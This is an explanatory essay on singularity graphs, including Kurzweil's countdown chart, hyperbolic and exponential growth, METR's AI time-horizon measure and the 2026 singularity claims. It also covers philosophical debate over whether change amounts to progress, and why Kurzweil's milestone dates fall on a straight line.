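# Change, progress and the assumptions behind singularity graphs

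## What does a singularity graph show?

A singularity graph plots a quantity, such as the number of people alive or the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI), that rises so steeply over time that it seems to leave the chart at a particular date. Writers on technology call that date, or the upheaval they expect around it, "the singularity". Since 1960 engineers, economists and futurists have drawn such graphs for population, economic output, inventions and AI. Readers have taken very different lessons from them, partly because they merge three questions: how fast the quantity rises, whether the rise can continue, and whether it is good. A graph directly shows only how fast the quantity rises, and how fast that appears depends on the axes.

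### Four graphs

The best known singularity graph comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. His "Countdown to Singularity" appears in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. It charts milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Two billion years separate the origin of life from cells, and fourteen separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The line runs downward because the gaps between milestones shrink.

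World population is the oldest of the four. In *Doomsday*, an article in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) collected 24 estimates of the number of people on Earth between the time of Christ and 1958. The vertical axis shows population, and the horizontal axis shows the years left before a date in late 2026 at which their equation reaches infinity.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, did something similar for world output, the value of all goods and services people produce in a year. His series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion and ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion, both in 1990 dollars. The early figures are rough. He calculated the first by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by $400 each, a standard figure for bare subsistence.

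The newest graph plots AI models by release date on the horizontal axis and "time horizon" on the vertical axis, as Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

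METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how long tasks take a human, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon may reliably succeed at some two-hour tasks and reliably fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would need longer than a colleague who knows the code.

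*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR warned that the tasks it then had could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

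### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time never changes. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity gets bigger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Logistic growth is almost exponential at first and slows as it nears a ceiling.

Von Foerster and colleagues distinguished exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth by how a larger population affects growth per head. If it has no effect, growth is exponential. If crowding reduces growth per head, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles, growth is logistic. They proposed that larger numbers increase growth per head in humans, because people can communicate and cooperate. That assumption leads to hyperbolic growth.

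The table shows four hypothetical quantities. Each starts at 100 and initially grows by 10% a year. The logistic one has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 122 | 125 | 122 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 200 | 162 |
| 8 | 180 | 223 | 500 | 213 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 | 232 |
| 10 | 200 | 272 | infinite | 252 |
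| 20 | 300 | 739 | no value | 506 |
| 50 | 600 | 14,841 | no value | 966 |

After two years the four quantities are so close that a measurement error of a few per cent would hide the difference. By year nine the hyperbolic quantity is four times the exponential one, and at year ten its equation no longer gives a finite value. Its first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit within ten years. The exponential quantity doubles about every seven years and has a finite value at every date.

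### What the axes do

Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear scale and equal multiples on a logarithmic, or log, scale, so on a log scale 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. Exponential growth curves upward on a linear scale but becomes a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic, because it doubles at regular intervals and each doubling adds the same height. With the same log axis, hyperbolic growth still curves upward, while logistic growth starts nearly straight and then flattens.

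Roodman plotted his output series three ways, showing how the choice of axes changes its shape. With two linear axes the series looks like a hockey stick, almost flat for twelve thousand years and then nearly vertical. With a log scale for output, the curve rises more gradually but keeps steepening, and a straight line fits it badly. This means the world economy has grown faster than exponentially. The third version is a log-log chart, with time also on a log scale, so that 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047 are equally spaced. The points then lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as small deviations from it.

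A log scale for time needs more care than a log scale for money. It can't show zero or negative numbers, so whoever draws it must pick a year to count back from, and the chart never reaches that year. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, which plots how long the world economy took to double, counts back from 2020 and calls the choice arbitrary. Kurzweil counts back from the present. Roodman got 2047 from his statistical model. Von Foerster and colleagues also estimated their date from the data, and they point out that the population figures fall on a straight line only if the date is right.

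Two log-log charts can look much alike but rest on different assumptions. A straight line on Roodman's axes represents a quantity that approaches infinity in 2047. The countdown chart has no such date built in, and Kurzweil rejects attempts to extend its line into the future.

### The knee that moves

An exponential curve on linear axes seems to stay nearly flat, turn a corner, and rise steeply just before the chart ends. This appearance has misled many readers. Kurzweil calls the corner the "knee of the curve", and in *The Six Epochs* he wrote that technology was then beginning to reach it.

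The apparent corner in an exponential curve comes from the range of years plotted. On a chart of the table's exponential quantity up to year 70, the top is the final value, about 110,000. The curve is at half that height at year 63, one doubling time before the right-hand edge. It is at a quarter two doublings before the edge and at an eighth three doublings before, around year 49. Everything earlier lies near the bottom. On a chart of the same quantity up to year 140, the top is about 120 million, the curve is again at half height seven years before the edge, and the corner again seems to fall in the last couple of decades. Year 70, where the first chart was nearly vertical, is now at less than a thousandth of the height, in what looks like the flat part. A chart that covers only one doubling looks almost straight, with no visible corner.

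After reading Kurzweil's opening pages, the blogger amitp (2005) objected that "Exponential curves do not have knees." Commenters replied that Kurzweil surely knew this, and that the knee might be the point at which a technology starts to affect most people's daily lives. Kurzweil (2006) argued much the same in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. He agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and gave the early internet as an example. When the network grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, it interested a few thousand scientists. Three later doublings, from 10 million to 80 million, followed the same curve but had far greater consequences.

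This is a fair defence, but it changes the claim. The turning point now depends on what a given number of nodes can do for people. To locate it, someone has to explain which number matters and why, because the curve alone doesn't show this.

### Leaving the chart

"Off the chart" can describe three different situations. The axis may be too short, in which case even linear growth will run past the top. The curve may be very steep but still finite at every date. Or the equation may have a vertical asymptote, a date at which its value goes to infinity, so no axis is tall enough.

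Making the chart taller is a practical way to tell the three kinds of growth apart. If the vertical axis stops at 1,000, the linear quantity in the table leaves the chart in year 90, the exponential one in year 23 and the hyperbolic one in year 9. If the axis stops at 2,000, the linear quantity leaves in year 190 and the exponential one in year 30, but the hyperbolic one leaves only six months later than before. Doubling the height again delays the hyperbolic quantity by another three months, and it leaves by year 10 however tall the chart is.

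Kurzweil expected growth rates "so steep as to appear essentially vertical" before the middle of this century, but noted that they would still be mathematically finite. The 1960 population equation and the line through Roodman's data, however, have true asymptotes. Roodman extended that line and projected output of $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later. He calls this future impossible and finds it puzzling that a model which fits the past so well leads there.

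### What people mean by "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a finite value. The simplest case is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Hyperbolic growth has a singularity in this sense, but exponential growth does not.

Kurzweil means something different by "singularity", though his wording has sometimes blurred the two meanings. In 2005 he described it as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", which suggests infinity. A year later, in his response to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, he said that infinity was irrelevant. His metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot see. Change would be so deep that people living before it would find it hard, though not impossible, to foresee what came afterwards. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have meant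 something similar in the 1950s, when he reportedly spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not continue in its familiar form.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, supplied a mechanism in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. Kurzweil's chapter ends its quotation there, but Marcus's *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* includes Good's proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

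None of these senses implies another. Good's loop could run for several rounds and then stop at some limit without anything becoming infinite. The population equation goes to infinity without any intelligent machines. The future could become impossible to foresee even if every measured curve stayed ordinary.

The distinctions became a public matter in 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had written in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that humanity was "past the event horizon", and on 25 July 2026 he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, posted much the same thing that month. In November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers unsolved since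 1859. *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'* (Mint, 2026) quotes Musk's "Welcome to the Singularity" in response to the proof.

Marcus, a scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, had complained in July that none of these executives had defined the word. He tried several definitions and thought that all of them failed, because people could still switch the systems off, had not merged with machines, and had built nothing that matched Good's description. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun answered Musk's November post by asking how there could be superintelligence without fully autonomous driving, when most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney,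 who criticized the vertical axis and wrote that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". If they are right, a time horizon chart tracks one kind of ability and cannot show machines overtaking people in general.

Altman's essay comes nearer to a definition than Marcus allows. It describes AI-assisted AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is Good's loop at an early stage. It also accurately describes the moving knee, noting that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is one smooth curve. But if the curve is smooth and every point on it looks like every other, its shape cannot support the announcement that the singularity arrived in July 2026. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a partial answer by comparing the situation to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses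 the event horizon without noticing. That may be so, but then the people inside cannot use what they see around them as evidence that they have crossed, and would need a test chosen beforehand. Marcus had one, a list of ten tasks from an earlier bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and in July he counted at most two as done.

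## Is change the same thing as progress?

People discussing the singularity often treat four claims as one: time passed, something changed, the change had a direction, and the direction was towards something better. Each claim can be true without the next being true. In *The Idea of History*, the British philosopher Collingwood imagined a community where the average fisher's daily catch rises from five fish to ten. Suppose three such villages keep records of the daily catch.

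| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First village | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second village | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Third village | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

As time passed, the catch stayed the same in the first village, changed with no consistent direction in the second, and rose every year in the third. Stronger nets may explain the rise, and people in the third village may now be well fed and finished with work by noon. Or the nets could be so fine that they also take the young fish, and the lake will be empty by year eight. The five numbers are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the change was for the better.

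### Time without change

Everyone agrees that change takes time, but philosophers have long disputed whether time can pass without change. Aristotle, Hume and McTaggart all held that it can't. Shoemaker (1969), in *Time Without Change*, tried to show that people could have good evidence that a year had passed in which nothing changed.

Sydney Shoemaker imagined a world with three regions. Each region sometimes freezes for exactly a year. Nothing in it moves, grows or decays, and people in the other regions can watch but cannot enter. When the freeze ends, a beer poured just beforehand still has its foam, and a man stopped halfway through a sentence finishes it without noticing a gap. The inhabitants have recorded that region A freezes every third year, B every fourth and C every fifth. A and B should therefore freeze together every twelfth year, A and C every fifteenth, and B and C every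 twentieth, and each time the people in the remaining region see it happen. By the same rule, all three should freeze together every sixtieth year. Nobody could observe that year, but the inhabitants would have reason to believe it happened.

They could instead conclude that all three regions skip their freeze in the sixtieth year. Shoemaker thinks this rule is more complicated, and that it appeals mainly to people who already believe changeless time is impossible. It is harder to explain how a total freeze could end. The world is in the same state at the last instant of the freeze as at the first, so if that state were enough to restart things, it would have restarted them at once. Shoemaker has to suppose that the fact that a state has lasted a year can itself be a cause. He accepts that nobody would believe this of the actual world, but he sees no contradiction in it.

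Philosophers still disagree about Shoemaker's argument that time can pass without change. Kierland's *Time may pass even in a universe that doesn't change* explains that much depends on whether time exists in its own right or is only an ordering of events. If it exists in its own right, time without change is possible. Warmbrod's *Time, change and time without change* finds Shoemaker's argument unsound but defends a revised version with the same conclusion.

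Shoemaker notes that physics implies the actual universe is always changing, so no real chart will contain a frozen year. Even so, the passing of years on the horizontal axis is no evidence about the quantity on the vertical axis. In the first village, the sun rose and the fishers aged while the catch stayed at five.

The difference between change and progress is easy to forget when writers use years as a unit of progress. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil estimated that the twentieth century achieved about twenty years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and that the twenty-first would achieve about twenty thousand. The comparison is meaningful only if a year at the 2000 rate stands for a definite amount of something, which the estimate doesn't specify.

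### Direction without a push

A quantity can also keep moving in one direction without anything pushing it that way. The best known case is the history of life, which began with single cells and now includes whales and people. This looks like a drive towards complexity. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer went further and defined progress as increasing complexity. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* quotes his formula, "an advance from homogeneity of structure to heterogeneity of structure", which he applied to stars, rocks, languages and societies, and also used to rank human races.

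Stephen Jay Gould, an American palaeontologist, argued in *Full House* (1996) that life could become more complex without any drive towards complexity. He pictured a drunk staggering along a pavement between the wall of a bar and the gutter. Each stagger is as likely to go one way as the other, but the man can't pass through the wall, so sooner or later he falls into the gutter. Life likewise started near a lower limit, because nothing much simpler than the first cells could live, so its lineages had room to spread only towards greater complexity.

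A small calculation shows the effect. Sixty-four lineages start at complexity 0, the wall. At each step, half the lineages at every level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at the wall, where the other half stay put.

| Complexity | Start | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 6 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 64 | 32 | 24 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
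| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.53 |

The maximum climbs from 0 to 6, and even the average rises. Yet a lineage away from the wall is never more likely to go up than down, and the most common level after six steps is still 0. Gould thought the history of life looks much like this. Bacteria were there at the start and remain the most common living things, while a few lineages have become far more complex. A graph of only the most complex creature alive at each date shows a steady climb but leaves out all other life.

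Biologists who see driven trends reply that a rising maximum doesn't rule out a push either. The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea proposed ways to tell trends with a push from those without one in *Mechanisms of Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (1994). One is to check whether the minimum also rises. Another is to compare ancestors with descendants and count how often the descendants score higher. Suppose three quarters of the lineages in the table moved up at each step instead of half. After three steps, 27 of the 64 would be at level 3 and 7 at the wall, compared with 8 and 24 without the push.

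Some trends do look driven. In *Cope's Rule in the Evolution of Marine Animals* (2015), Heim, Knope and colleagues found that the average body volume of marine animals had grown about 150-fold since the Cambrian period, more than undirected drift from a small start could explain. Most of the growth came from groups of larger animals branching into more kinds. Richard Dawkins, reviewing Gould's book in *Human Chauvinism* (1997), thought progress should be measured by how well a lineage's features work together for its way of life, rather than by complexity. Predators and prey improve in this respect over millions of years because each adapts to the other.

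These replies are compatible with much of what Gould said. Life as a whole can spread out from a lower limit on complexity while particular groups follow driven trends. Size in sea animals is also a narrower subject than complexity in all living things.

Technology differs from the drunk's walk because engineers aim at something, so we don't need a wall to explain why chips got faster. But a chart of the best AI model at each date still plots a maximum. It doesn't show what the typical model, or the typical person who uses one, can do.

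### Better for whom, by what standard, and over what period?

The word "progress" does not always imply improvement. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the subject, points out that it can mean simply moving along a path, as when doctors speak of the progress of a disease. Kurzweil introduces exponential growth with an example that fits this meaning. The owner of a lake sees lily pads covering less than 1 per cent of it, goes away for a few weeks, and returns after seven doublings to find the lake covered and the fish dead. The growth has a clear direction but is bad for the owner and the fish.

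The Finnish philosopher von Wright (1993), in *The Tree of Knowledge and Other Essays*, treated change, growth and development as factual notions, and progress as a value notion because it implies that the later state is better. He allowed, however, that whether one means works better than another is a question of fact. For example, anyone can check whether a new net catches more fish than an old one, but whether catching more fish is good is a judgement about ends, which measuring the catch cannot settle.

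Von Wright went further, holding that people confer value on things and that the only test of progress in living conditions is how the people concerned value their own situation. Figures for literacy, sanitation or income can't prove progress by themselves. Niiniluoto (2011), in *Progress by Enlightenment*, objected that this makes progress too easy to achieve. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* a drug keeps everyone content, and people can also become satisfied by expecting less. Von Wright's earlier work had judged welfare by objective conditions as well as by feelings.

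Niiniluoto seems right about contentment, but the objection doesn't undermine the distinction between growth and progress. Neither does moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. Even if the right standard exists independently of people's preferences, someone still has to apply it to a population curve, which shows only numbers of people.

Niiniluoto defines a step from A to B as progressive if B is better than A by standard S. To apply this definition to history, we also have to specify two dates and a subject, which may be a person, a village, a science or humanity as a whole. A change between those dates is progress for that subject if its condition is better by standard S at the later date.

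Whether a change counts as progress depends on who is affected, the standard used and the period measured. In the third village, the fishers have more food in year five than in year one, which is progress for them by the standard of food, but not for the fish. If the lake is empty by year eight, the fishers' progress between years one and five is part of a decline between years one and eight. Turgot and Condorcet, two eighteenth-century French writers, used a longer period to argue the opposite case, that wars and conquests could be short-term setbacks within a long-term improvement.

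Collingwood was most interested in who judges whether a change is progress. When a new method catches more fish, an older fisher may see it as decadence, because he wants five fish a day and the life that goes with the old method, including its religious and social customs. Younger people have often never understood the old life well enough to compare the two, even if they seem to have judged the new method an improvement. A historian has to ask what people did with the extra fish or leisure and what they gave up for them, as well as how many fish they caught.

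### When standards conflict

A change that is better on one standard and no worse on any other is easy to judge. Most large changes aren't like that. Suppose the third village's catch doubles while the stock of fish in the lake falls by 40 per cent. If the catch has a weight of *w* and the stock a weight of 1 − *w*, the combined index changes by 100*w* − 40(1 − *w*) per cent. With equal weights it rises by 30 per cent. With a weight of 0.2 on the catch it falls by 12 per cent. The index rises when the catch's weight is above two sevenths and falls when it is below, and no one can tell from the fishing records which side is correct.

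Published indices have the same problem. Niiniluoto reports that in 2010 Norway came first on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which averages health, education and living standards. It came 86th on the Happy Planet Index, where Costa Rica came first. That index multiplies life satisfaction by life expectancy and divides by ecological footprint, so using more natural resources lowers a country's score. Both indices could be right about Norway, because they reflect different values.

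Collingwood held that progress means solving new problems without losing the solutions to old ones, so that there is gain and no loss. If there is any loss, he thought, nobody can weigh it against the gain. Taken literally, this rules out nearly every change. Slaveholders lost a great deal when slavery was abolished, but few people now would hesitate to call abolition progress for that reason.

The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes the philosopher Dale Jamieson's more moderate approach. He starts from cases that any plausible measure of moral progress should recognise, such as the abolition of slavery and the reduction of poverty, and notes that quite different moral theories can agree on them. He concedes that the list may reflect his own liberal culture.

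But agreement on clear cases doesn't give a complete ranking. The earlier version of the entry raises the question of whether a society that becomes richer and less equal has improved. For some pairs of states of a society, there may be no answer to which is better. In those cases, reporting the gains and losses separately is more honest than adding them up. A single line rising towards a date is also a poor fit for the modest idea of progress that philosophers are converging on, according to the current entry. On this idea, progress is possible but not guaranteed, happens in particular places and domains, and can go backwards.

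### How progress came to mean all four claims

In *The Idea of Progress* (1920), the Irish historian J. B. Bury defined the idea as the belief that humanity has been advancing slowly in "a definite and desirable direction", and the inference that it will continue to do so indefinitely. This is a stronger idea than change because it includes a direction, a judgment that the direction is good, and a forecast. Bury argued that Enlightenment thinkers were the first to establish it. Plato and Aristotle had seen human affairs as cyclical, and Hesiod had described a decline from a golden age to an iron one.

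Later scholars disputed the dating. Nisbet, in *The Idea of Progress*, says their work "utterly destroyed" the claim that the ancient world had no belief in progress. Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of belief in progress. An ancient writer could think that knowledge and crafts had improved without expecting them to keep improving for ever.

The full version of the belief in progress certainly existed by the eighteenth century. Von Wright traces it to a 1688 essay in which the French writer Fontenelle said human wisdom would grow without end. About a century later, while hiding from the Terror of the French Revolution, Condorcet extended the belief to morality and to equality between nations, and held that every scientific discovery benefits humanity. Belief in progress flourished in the nineteenth century, but many thinkers gave it up after the world wars and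 the Holocaust.

Singularity writers have revived parts of Bury's definition, especially its forecast. But Kurzweil doesn't promise that everything will turn out well, and he calls the singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian". He more often blurs change with improvement by using the word "progress" for both the speed of technical change and its achievements.

### The case for linking change to progress

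The four claims are distinct, but they can be related in practice. Some processes select for improvement, and where they operate, change is evidence of progress even if it isn't the same thing.

Over a few generations, people try far more tools, foods and habits than they keep. They drop what serves them badly and copy neighbours who do better, so the things that last are the ones their users prefer. This is close to von Wright's own criterion, and it explains why so few people who have had clean running water go back to carrying buckets. Users' choices also provide the standard that critics say no one has supplied.

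The argument works best when the person choosing bears the consequences and can easily change back. Often neither is true. Von Wright's example is a town centre that fills with banks and offices because the location suits them. The companies get what they prefer, but rents rise, small shops close, and residents move to the edge of town and spend hours travelling to work.

People can also get stuck with something nobody prefers. For example, a hundred people might use a messaging system that gives each of them one unit of benefit for every other user, when a new system would give two. If everyone moved, each person would get 198 units instead of 99. But the first person to move would get nothing, so everyone stays. Economists call this lock-in, and it means that a system can survive because it is hard to leave rather than because it is good.

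Arms races cause a different problem. If two hostile countries each double their missiles, neither gains an advantage and both pay for the extra weapons. Yet each prefers to keep its new missiles as long as the other does, so every step passes the test of preference. Burglars' tools pass it too, since burglars keep the ones that work best for them. Dawkins's predators and prey are in a similar race. A gazelle that runs faster than its ancestors escapes no more often if the cheetahs have also sped up.

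Science has a better claim to progress because it has standards for judging it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* quotes the historian George Sarton, who thought that progress had a "definite and unquestionable meaning" only in science. The philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan suggested measuring scientific progress by the capacity to solve problems. A theory that predicts everything its predecessor did and more has gained without losing anything, which even Collingwood would call progress.

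Harm to third parties doesn't affect this standard, since a correct prediction stays correct whoever suffers from it. Lock-in is a more serious problem. Kuhn held that in ordinary periods a shared framework determines which problems scientists work on, and that a revolution changes how they interpret their observations, so it may be impossible to compare science before and after a revolution by simply counting solved problems. Niiniluoto answers that growing success in prediction and practice is still good evidence that theories are getting closer to the truth. That seems enough to defend scientific progress, but not Condorcet's further claim that every discovery benefits humanity. Nuclear physicists solved their problems very well, and their solutions were used in both reactors and an arms race that could have killed hundreds of millions of people.

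A third argument is an attempt to avoid choosing a standard. Health, art, leisure and the protection of nature are different aims, but knowledge, energy and intelligence help with all of them. Someone can therefore think it is good to be more capable without knowing which aim matters most. This argument is the most relevant to AI, which its developers value because it is so general.

This argument is strong for a single person with decent aims and no rivals. In a society, a capability that serves almost any purpose serves everyone's aims at once, including fraud and conquest, and rivals use some of it to cancel out each other's gains. Kurzweil accepts part of this, writing that the singularity "will also amplify the ability to act on our destructive inclinations". To conclude that more capability will make the world better, one needs a further premise, for example that defenders gain more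 from it than attackers do, or that people with good aims control most of it. Either may be true in a given case, but a capability curve contains no information about them. Lock-in makes the premise more important, because a group that gains enough power early could prevent later corrections.

Kurzweil also builds value into his definition of the direction of change. He says his charts show growth in order and complexity, and in the second chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* he defines order as information that fits a purpose, so more order means a better fit. A long string of random digits has a lot of information but little order in this sense, and a simpler design can have more order than a complicated one. He takes the purpose to be survival for living things, and a better engine for a program that designs jet engines.

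This improves on Spencer, since variety by itself no longer counts as progress. But it measures only how well something serves a purpose, which von Wright had already classed as a matter of fact, and leaves open whether the purpose is worth serving. When a bacterium evolves resistance to an antibiotic, its information fits its purpose better than before, so its order has increased, even though the patient is worse off. A more accurate missile also has more order. The purposes change too, from the survival of a cell to the needs of someone writing a letter on a personal computer, and it is unclear what common scale could measure both. Collingwood made a similar point about the bird and the extinct archaeopteryx. He held that the bird grew out of the archaeopteryx but is something different, and that "each is trying to be itself".

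### Growth, technology and benefit

Even someone who values technology for its own sake has to check that the rising curve measures technology. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt, doubts that the usual curve does. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he describes a chart of productivity since the dawn of humanity that rises very gradually until about 1750 and then shoots up. People take it as evidence that technology is accelerating. He points out that capitalism also began to spread around 1750, and that new markets and a finer division of labour are not technological progress.

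If two neighbours who look after their own children start paying each other to do it, measured output rises even though no one has invented anything. Adam Smith thought in 1776 that most growth in the productivity of labour came from dividing tasks more finely, which can happen with the same tools. So Nordmann is right that output and technology are separate. But he doesn't estimate how much of the rise in output since 1750 came from technology and how much from other changes, and engines and electricity plainly account for some of it.

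A technology can improve on some measure without benefiting people more. Nordmann gives the example of devices that let people send signals to a computer straight from the brain. They carried 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts extrapolated from these figures that the devices would match the speed of speech by 2020. The measure left out how hard a person has to concentrate to send each bit. Similarly, chips can take more and more measurements from one drop of blood, but doctors already have more data about the body than they can use.

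Nordmann's best known argument compares his grandmother's life with his own. She was born in the 1880s and lived to see electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, most vaccines, computers and the atomic bomb. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. Nordmann was born in 1956 and thinks the inventions of his own lifetime have made far less difference.

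The comparison is a little unfair to the later period. His grandmother's period covered about eighty years and his only fifty-two, and he was writing before smartphones had spread and long before today's AI. A reader who began with the same impression listed what had changed since about 1957 and ended up with dozens of entries, including MRI scanners, satellite navigation, mobile phones and the internet.

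The choice of standard matters more than the length of either list. Nordmann judges inventions by whether they "mattered greatly in human terms", while his opponents count things like computing power. Computing power can double many times over, but child mortality can't fall by more than 100 per cent. Once it has fallen by 80 per cent, all later medical advances together can save at most a quarter as many children per thousand born as the earlier ones did. Progress measured by child mortality therefore has to slow down eventually, even if medical technology keeps improving at an increasing rate.

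## Why do the events in Kurzweil's countdown chart fall on a straight line?

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" plots about twenty milestones, with each one's age on the horizontal axis and the time until the next one on the vertical axis, both on log scales. The last point is the personal computer, at an age of about thirty years. The World Wide Web came next, but it is not plotted because the list contains no later milestone.

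The points lie close to a straight line over about eight powers of ten. Kurzweil takes this as evidence that evolution has kept accelerating, first in biology and then in technology. He may be right, but the line also depends on who chose the milestones and on measuring every age from the present.

### Who chose the milestones

The first version of the chart reflects Kurzweil's own view of which developments mattered. Kurzweil published source notes for it, although Korotayev (2018) complained in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that the source of the chart's data "remains entirely obscure". *Chart Countdown to Singularity* lists papers on fossils and early humans, a picture history of wheels, an encyclopedia and the Computer History Museum's timeline. These sources support the dates, but they don't explain why the chart includes reptiles but not flowering plants.

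Some critics said that Kurzweil had plotted only the points that fit. Kurzweil (2006) answered that he had then turned to lists of events by people who weren't trying to prove or disprove his argument, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the American Museum of Natural History and the Encyclopaedia Britannica. His book overlays fifteen lists on one chart. The lists disagree about dates such as those of the beginnings of agriculture and language, so the points form a straight band instead of a thin line.

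Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, says he collected this data for his own articles. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes how he combined 302 entries, sorted them into time intervals that get longer further back, looked for clusters, and averaged the dates in each cluster to get one "canonical milestone". This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to five years before 2000. Kurzweil left out the Big Bang and plotted the other 27 in another version of the chart. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) traces all four of Kurzweil's milestone charts to this data, which is hard to reconcile with the separate source notes for the first two.

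Modis acknowledges the weaknesses of the lists. Only twelve of the fifteen were independent. The biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate, sent one without dates, so Modis added them himself. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and one source was an assignment that a biology professor posted online for a class. Most lists covered only the period their authors specialised in.

### What the line means

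Suppose four events happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gaps between them are 500, 250 and 125 years, so each gap is half the age of the event that begins it. More generally, if each gap *g* is a fixed fraction *c* of that event's age *a*, then *g* = *ca*, and log *g* = log *a* + log *c*. Plotting *g* against *a* on two log axes therefore gives a straight line with a slope of one.

If the ages keep halving, the next events happened 62.5 and 31.25 years ago, and after ten halvings from 1,000 years the latest event is less than a year old. All the gaps between events add up to 1,000 years, so infinitely many events fit in before the present. They cluster near the present because their ages are counted from it.

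Modis's milestones follow this pattern quite closely. The table shows seven of them.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Gap as share of age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 | 41% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
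| Printing press | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Modern physics | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |

Over the whole list, the share ranges from about 35% to 90%, with a median of about half. It can't exceed 100%, because the next milestone must also have happened before the present. The chart covers nine powers of ten, so the difference between 35% and 90% takes up only about a twentieth of its height, and even quite irregular gaps look like a line.

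### Could selective memory produce the line?

A list with the same number of events for every tenfold increase in age gives the same straight line. With three events per tenfold increase, the ages are 1,000, 464, 215, 100, 46, 22 and 10 years, and the gap between each event and the next is 54% of the earlier event's age. Modis's list has almost three events per tenfold increase.

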